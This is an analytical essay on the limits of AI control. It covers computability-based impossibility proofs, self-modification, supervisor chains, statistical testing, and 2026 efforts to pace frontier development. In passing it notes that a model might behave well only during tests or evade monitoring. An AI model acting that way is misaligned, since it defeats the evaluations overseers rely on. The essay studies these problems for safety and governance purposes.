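Only the paradox has the form of a proof, and it proves very little. No person or machine can carry out every sentence phrased as an order, but a car that can't comply with "Disobey!" can still stop every time a passenger tells it to. A later survey of such results, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), lists the uncontrollability of AI in its table as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions".

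The objection to delegated control is a serious philosophical argument about whose values should count, but someone who would welcome wiser guidance can reject it. For implicit and aligned control, Yampolskiy asserts a trade-off between safety and control without deriving it.

Much of the rest consists of quotations from people who think control is possible or impossible, and Yampolskiy admits that neither side offers rigorous proofs. He also borrows theorems from other fields. According to one, by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence, because they can't model one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

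Yampolskiy also quotes a more convincing argument. Even if a company proves that its AI system is safe and releases it, somebody else could copy the program, remove the safeguards and distribute the result, or build an unsafe system independently. A proof about one system therefore doesn't make the world safe. However, this is a problem of security and law, and logic alone doesn't determine how often it will happen.

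Yampolskiy deliberately focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

More rigorous arguments come from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof goes roughly like this:

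1. Suppose there is a program H that always correctly reports whether a program p stops when it runs on an input x.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the code of any program p, D uses H to find out whether p stops when it runs on its own code. If H reports that p stops, D loops forever. If H reports that p never stops, D stops.
3. Run D on its own code. If H reports that D stops, D loops forever. If H reports that D never stops, D stops.
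4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. "Prints the letter X at some point" is such a property. "Has fewer than a hundred lines" is not, because it concerns the program's text. The proof turns any method for detecting such a property into a solution to the halting problem:

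- Choose a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, choose a q that lacks it and argue the same way.)
- Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, behaves exactly like q.
- If T stops, the new program has the property. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.
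- A method that detected the property in every program would therefore reveal whether T stops, which no method can do for every T.

Rice's theorem also covers whether an AI system has a particular goal, if goals are defined by behaviour. No program can therefore examine code and determine correctly, for every possible AI system, whether it has that goal.

### Can a program detect a harmful superintelligence?

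Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) can determine whether a program R will harm humans when its input is D, the state of the world. They then write a program, HaltHarm, which runs some program T on an input I and then harms humans. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T stops. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so no such function can exist.

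To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program on any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can always decide correctly whether to let it act. This conclusion is weaker than their title suggests. They accept that people can predict what some programs will do, and they think the best practical result would be an error rate as small as we like but never zero.

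The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build a very capable system that doesn't.

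HaltHarm itself shows that we can sometimes make a safe decision about a program even when no algorithm can settle every case. No algorithm can determine for every input whether HaltHarm will cause harm, but any competent reviewer can see that some inputs will make it cause harm, and can refuse to run it.

### From all programs to one program

A program that controls the traffic lights at a crossroads might repeat four steps forever: north–south green, north–south amber, east–west green, east–west amber. Whenever one road has green or amber, the other has red. Checking the four steps proves that the two roads will never have green at once, even though the program never stops. The proof works because the program starts in a set of safe states and can't leave it.

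Researchers have used the same idea on much harder programs. The busy beaver problem is to find how long a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues cited it to show how hard prediction is, since about 40 five-state machines were unresolved at the time. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 machines. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that figure.

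No single method can determine for every machine whether it stops, so Blanchard and colleagues combined several specialised ones. Nearly all of these methods find a set of configurations that a machine can't leave and in which it never stops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

These methods also suggest how a reliable safety checker could work. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". A safety checker could likewise answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and developers could refuse to release anything it didn't mark as safe. Rice's theorem allows such a checker to be right whenever it answers "safe" or "unsafe", and implies only that it will answer "unknown" for some systems, some of which may be safe.

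However, CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs doesn't remove all the difficulty. One 25-state Turing machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If they are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that this machine runs forever. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, even deciding which six-state machines stop requires solving a hard problem in number theory.

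Engineers who write a program themselves can usually avoid making its safety depend on an unsolved problem such as Goldbach's conjecture. But a language model's weights come from training, and ordinary training doesn't favour weights that make safety easy to prove.

### Systems that are certain to halt

One response is to build only AI systems that can be verified, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with parts that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but even 300 bits would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests.

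Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the system's outputs with a judge function, which checks each one and replaces any that is unacceptable with a harmless default. This ensures that every output passes the check, provided the model always finishes running. An agent runs its model in a loop that might never end, so they also limit the number of steps.

They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, since someone could use the same construction to build a system that is provably misaligned. They also say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function.

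Knowing that a program always halts doesn't make every question about its safety decidable either, unless the size of its inputs is also limited. For any program T, one can write a new program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints "harm" if T has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. The new program halts for every n, but deciding whether it would ever print "harm" requires deciding whether T halts, which is the halting problem. The traffic lights show that a system can be proven safe without halting. A safety proof depends on whether designers can keep the system's structure simple enough to prove the property they need.

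In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, the mathematician Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem. He accepts that a checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But a system that modifies itself may move to another configuration, so he asks for a guarantee covering every finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita adds that even a single finite case may be far too large to check. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

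The point about size is a serious practical objection. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters less, for the same reason as Rice's. Some statements about every finite structure have very short proofs, such as that every nonempty finite queue has a last person. Engineers need to prove one statement about one design, and no theorem rules out their finding a proof.

### Does a certified property survive self-modification?

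Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns persistence. Suppose that someone has certified an AI system as safe and the system then rewrites its own code. He represents the rewriting by a rule Φ, which turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). His theorem has three conditions:

- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the current one.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
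- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether rewriting leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof reduces this question to Rice's theorem:

1. Let Q be the property that a program is safe both before and after rewriting, or unsafe both before and after.
2. Q depends only on the program's behaviour.
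3. The silent program has Q, because it is unsafe before and after. The safe program that becomes unsafe lacks Q.
4. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm can detect Q in every program.

From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers a trade-off between generality and certification. He claims that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he classes as narrow AI.

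The theorem is correct, but this trade-off doesn't follow from it. The theorem covers all programs, including those not known to be safe now, while a certificate may show that the current version is safe. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and rewriting leaves it able to answer only the input 0. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next version won't be.

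A system doesn't have to stop changing to be provably safe, either. Suppose each version of a program prints one whole number, and "safe" means that the number is even. Each rewrite adds 4 to the number, except that 2 becomes 3. If a program prints nothing, its next version also prints nothing. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. A program that now prints 4 will next print 8, then 12, then 16. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can easily prove that every version will be safe.

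A weaker conclusion does hold. No algorithm can decide, for every certified system and every rewriting rule, whether safety will survive the rewrite. The proof uses a set of harmless programs, each of which prints the code of some program T, and a rule that rewrites each one into a program that runs T and then harms someone. The rewritten program does harm if and only if T stops, and no algorithm can decide whether T stops for every T.

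Developers who want a lasting guarantee must restrict how a system can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself. None of these theorems determines how much it would lose. For today's models, the nearest equivalent to rewriting is further training. Developers decide when to do it, but they can't prove that it preserves a model's goals.

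### Supervising one AI system with another

Developers might try to avoid the problem by having a second AI system verify the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A weaker supervisor can check only part of the first system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to understand everything would itself be a general, self-modifying AI and would need its own supervisor, so the last supervisor in the chain would always be unverified.

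This argument assumes that the supervisors modify themselves. Developers could instead keep a supervisor fixed, or restore it from a stored copy before each task. A simple checker can also do more than the argument assumes when the stronger system has to supply the evidence. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which programs that could not have found the proof can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

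Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar arrangement for AI, called proof-carrying code. The AI system has to attach a proof of safety to each action, and a simple program checks the proof before allowing the action. This also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be a fixed program that they inspect carefully. If a system has to prove that a successor using the same reasoning is trustworthy, it also faces a difficulty related to Löb's theorem.

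### A theorem has an exact statement

Besides checking the steps of Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm that it proved the right theorem. Mathlib already contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.

Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an operation that harms humans, and Melo and colleagues assume a function that can judge every output. Developers can define narrower properties exactly, for instance that an agent never sends data to a computer outside an approved list. Proving that property could be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the agent's permitted messages are harmless, because a message might persuade its reader to do something dangerous. To rule that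 out, developers would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the reader.

Specifying what to verify may be a bigger obstacle in practice than Rice's theorem, because developers would have to do it even if they had a perfect verifier.

### What the theorems exclude and what they leave open

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by the mechanism behind them. Rice's theorem and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues fall under deduction, the category concerned with what can be established with complete certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. More precisely, the results rule out a verifier that could correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe.

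The other categories are indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Some of these describe problems that AI developers face every day. For example, the same observations may fit several explanations, so a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only during tests can produce identical test results.

Developers can still look for probabilistic assurance. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a sequence of AI systems can pass every test and still be faulty. In his example, version n behaves correctly on inputs from 0 to n and badly on all larger ones, but its testers try only inputs from 0 to n. This depends on the test inputs being knowable in advance.

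Random tests are much harder to evade. If a system misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that 500 random tests all miss the fault is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But to be 95 per cent confident that a system misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the version they tested and to inputs like those they sampled. It may be worthless if the system can distinguish tests from real use.

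The theorems also do not rule out correcting errors. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever contact a forbidden computer, but a monitor with a complete log can easily check whether an agent has already done so and, if so, stop it. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the claim that people could not interrupt an AI system has been proved only under limited assumptions.

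Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if it is impossible to return from it to any desired state. Such an outcome can't be corrected afterwards, so a monitor has to detect the dangerous action before the agent completes it. This requires at least a short and reliable forecast of what the action will do.

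## Can governments and companies steer how AI develops?

No one has the control over AI development as a whole that a developer has over its own agents, which it can monitor and stop if they misbehave. AI development results from the decisions of researchers, investors, chipmakers, customers and officials in many countries, most of them reacting to one another. It is a social process, like the growth of a city or an economy. Social scientists have studied for almost a century why people who try to steer such processes often get something other than what they wanted.

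### Scattered knowledge and unwanted results

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a central planner lacks the knowledge needed to run an economy well. If someone knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a mathematical problem, and economists had already worked out the conditions that the solution must satisfy. But this knowledge is scattered among separate people in fragments that often contradict each other, and much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know why.

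A government that wanted to choose the best path for AI would face Hayek's knowledge problem. It would have to know which training methods are about to work and what customers would do with the results, and some of that knowledge belongs to engineers who have never written it down. Forbidding or delaying something takes far less knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials could do this without knowing the most valuable use of every chip, though they needed some idea of whether the delay would do more good than harm.

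In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton classified the ways such judgements go wrong. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists his causes as ignorance, complexity, error, immediate interests, basic values and public predictions. For Merton, error includes assuming that what worked before will work again. Immediate interests are the cause when people want one result so badly that they ignore the others, and basic values are the cause when people act out of duty without asking what will follow.

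Merton used "public predictions" to mean forecasts that defeat themselves because people act on them, as Marx's may have done. Forecasts about AI may also fulfil themselves. If a company announces that decisive AI is two years away, investors have a reason to fund its development and rivals have a reason to hurry.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could have done a lot about cars then, but nobody could have foreseen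 that people would live in suburbs where they need a car.

Different parts of AI are at different stages of this dilemma. Chatbots and coding agents are already part of ordinary work, so withdrawing them would be disruptive. AI that does nearly all AI research doesn't exist yet, so limiting it would disrupt much less, but supporters of a limit have to argue from forecasts. They may not have long to make their case. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's research organisation already gets 3.1 days of work from agents for each day of human work.

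Popper doubted that history could be predicted, so he distrusted grand plans and recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering. He thought reformers should make small changes, compare the results with what they expected, and avoid any reform so large that they couldn't tell which part of it caused which effect. Collingridge similarly advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they turn out to be wrong.

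Piecemeal reform is good advice as long as the results arrive before the technology has changed. Suppose a legislature takes a year to pass a rule and another year to evaluate it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will have grown about elevenfold by then, and the evaluation will describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei has an interest in how fast legislators think they must act, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on him. Piecemeal reform also assumes that people survive their mistakes and can undo them, which lock-in would prevent.

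### Could AI supply the missing knowledge?

The economist Oskar Lange thought computers had answered Hayek's objection to central planning. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he proposed putting the economy's equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. AI has revived this hope in a stronger form, because it can also help planners gather information, which was always harder than solving the equations. AI systems can read records that no ministry had the staff to read, and they can ask millions of people, in ordinary language, about things that official forms never recorded. Large companies also plan internally on a far larger scale than Lange would have expected.

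The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his working paper, he argues that AI will struggle to make some predictions for the same reason that central planners struggled, because it doesn't have enough data. Some outcomes, such as a coin toss, depend on too many variables to calculate, and others arise from complex systems whose parts influence one another. Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did "only slightly better" than chance. Whether two people will fall in love is even harder to predict, because it may depend on the weather that morning or something that happened to one of them at age six.

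Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" could predict even these outcomes, and that real systems can already forecast better than people alone in some conditions. He also accepts that, with good data, they might give accurate probability ranges, which could narrow as AI improves. He insists only that for some questions the range will stay too wide to be useful.

The contest took place before today's language models existed, and AI forecasters have since caught up with professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. This progress weakens the example somewhat, but Sunstein's argument holds despite most improvements in AI because a more capable model cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. Better recording would weaken the argument more, and people now tell chatbots a great deal that they would never have told a census-taker.

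Two difficulties would remain even with much better records. First, people who know that a planner will act on their answers have a reason to distort them. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity to get easier targets, and an AI company that expects a regulator to slow down whoever is ahead has the same motive to hide a breakthrough. Second, others will have AI too. If companies use it to invent products and find ways around rules, society will become harder to predict even as the planner's tools improve. I therefore expect AI to help governments most with narrow questions whose answers can soon be checked, such as which hospitals will run out of beds next week, and least with the direction of AI itself.

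### Two technologies that people did restrain

Restraint doesn't require anyone to know the best future for a technology. It requires that those who could break a limit expect to lose by doing so. In a very simple model, a company or country keeps to a limit if

g < p × F

where g is what it would gain by breaking the limit, p is the chance that others find out, and F is what it would lose if they did. Two well-known successes relied on different parts of this inequality.

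In 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared someone might create a dangerous microbe. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them within a few years as the danger appeared smaller.

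Here g was small, because a scientist who waited lost some months and perhaps a publication, and hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. The field was small enough that people would find out about cheating, and the main funder could withdraw its money. The episode also comes close to Popper's ideal, because the scientists could loosen the rules once they had learned more.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because a country might gain a great deal by building them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants, so inspectors can measure how much a country has, which raises p. Sanctions and the loss of powerful allies raise F, while American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan lowered g.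 South Africa built bombs and later dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped every country from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. The countries that already had weapons in 1968 kept them, so the treaty is better evidence that leading countries can hold others back than that they will restrain themselves.

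AI shares some of the conditions that helped with nuclear weapons. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips from very few suppliers and on data centres that are hard to hide. But a thief can copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. AI also has almost none of the conditions that made restraint easy for the biologists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was talking of a possible $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors now have the power over funding that the National Institutes of Health had in 1976, and most of them want AI to be developed quickly.

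### The July letter and the September accord

Many people inside the companies would like to change these conditions. On 28 July 2026, they published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads this as a request to prepare for later coordination, not to slow down now.

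The signatories proposed no measurement or limit and left the next step to the US government. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they did so because no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. OpenAI's behaviour in September fits this well. According to The Next Web, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

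Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could be valuable in an emergency, but neither country could use it to check how fast the other is developing AI.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president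 said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. An auditor can check whether a company has such controls and follows them. But a company could pass while developing AI as fast as it can, because the controls don't limit the pace of development.

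The company's own directors are the main people who can act on an audit. According to webindia123, the accord is only "morally binding" but leaves room for later legislation, so F consists of embarrassment and the possibility of a stricter law. That may be enough for duties that cost little. Because all six developers accept the same duties, complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the other five. But developers outside the accord, including those in China, have promised nothing.

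### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposals would set the value of F by law. In September he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace of development by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. At the end of November he outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the most advanced development generally. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

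The speed limit is unusually simple to measure, as the number of days between completing a new model and first using it to develop the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produced a new model every six months and did nothing useful while it waited, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 8 per cent, and 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers would carry on with the older model. Competition from rivals probably helps explain why the wait Anthropic accepts alone is several times shorter than the one it thinks right for everyone.

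Amodei calls his answer to the prisoner's dilemma the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the inequality, g would be negative, because a company that broke the limit would lose staff and customers. This is plausible for cheap or popular practices, but delaying a model that customers are waiting for is neither. The evidence is also limited to Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting.

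Competition also affects who sees the measurements. METR's staff had high-level access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic has published some figures of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted to check these figures, which is a good argument for giving evaluators a legal right to see such evidence and show it to a regulator.

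No regulator has these powers yet, and Amodei presents his plan as an early outline. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Karpf had already responded to the September essay by asking why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and why anyone should trust the head of the winning company to set the pace. This objection is stronger against voluntary pacing than against a law, which would bind Anthropic too, although the leader can also benefit from a law that keeps every company in its current position. Congress may revisit the question in January, when, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses.

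### A yardstick for limits

Any limit on capability needs a measurable quantity, such as the kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Its logarithm is the loss, or average surprise, that developers reduce in pre-training. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

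overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards before each step up.

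*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

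The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his comparison of loss with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
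| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed most of what happened in that time.

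A limit would also change what companies do, as Merton would have expected. Kaplan warns that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to gain capability, and that they could shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models. No one knows where to put the limit, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 is an informed guess about effects that will become clear only once a model reaches that level.

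Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, but it would also give people more to argue about and add more tests that could become obsolete. For now, only the companies can act on any of these numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves and say they want to work together, but they haven't agreed on a limit. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but can't tell which company is ahead. To stop at the same level, the companies would first have to give their models the same test, and each would have to believe the other's result.

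## Storing a goal and applying it in a changed world

Laws and voluntary agreements last only as long as people keep enforcing and renewing them. *AGI and Lock-in* describes another way to make an intention last, by entrusting it to an institution that AGI systems run without human staff. Such an institution would have to store its goal intact and apply it in a world its founders never knew. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard storage as almost solved, and most of their scheme deals with application.

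### Keeping every bit

Computers store information as bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and now and then a bit flips by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each of three copies has a 0.01 chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 0.00001, and with seven it is about 0.0000003, so each extra pair cuts the risk by a factor of roughly 30. In general, if each copy has a probability p below one half of being wrong, the probability that the majority of n copies is wrong is at most (4p(1 − p))^(n/2), which falls exponentially as n grows.

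A reader asked how much extra storage a goal would need to last a billion years. In his answer, Finnveden, the lead author, used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. In his scheme, the computer resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day, before errors can accumulate. He applied this scheme to a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
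|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of having survived without a flip |
| 3 | The petabyte contains a million or more errors |
| 5 | The whole petabyte is intact with a probability of 99.99% |

Keeping backups in different places protects against earthquakes and careless deletions. Finnveden adds five sites, which brings the total to 25 times the original storage. He thinks this is a small burden for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, but a serious one for everything else. More efficient error-correcting codes need far less space than plain repetition. The calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out drives. Anthropic's promise to keep old weights can't guarantee those conditions either.

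Calculations need protection as well, since one wrong intermediate result can spoil everything after it. The institution can break a long computation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common output. If n machines produce a wrong majority at any one step with probability e^(−cn), for some constant c, then a computation of w steps fails with probability of about w × e^(−cn). To keep that probability constant as w grows, n has to grow only in proportion to log w. If each machine fails one time in a hundred, nine machines per step keep the risk over a million steps at about 1 per cent, and nineteen keep it below 0.1 per cent over a trillion steps.

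Voting works on language models too, at least for one puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, and earlier attempts by language models had gone wrong within a few hundred. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent that saw only what it needed, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins with probability

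1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a hundred million. The system completed the puzzle without an error. But each move had one correct answer under rules that never changed, and few institutional decisions are like that.

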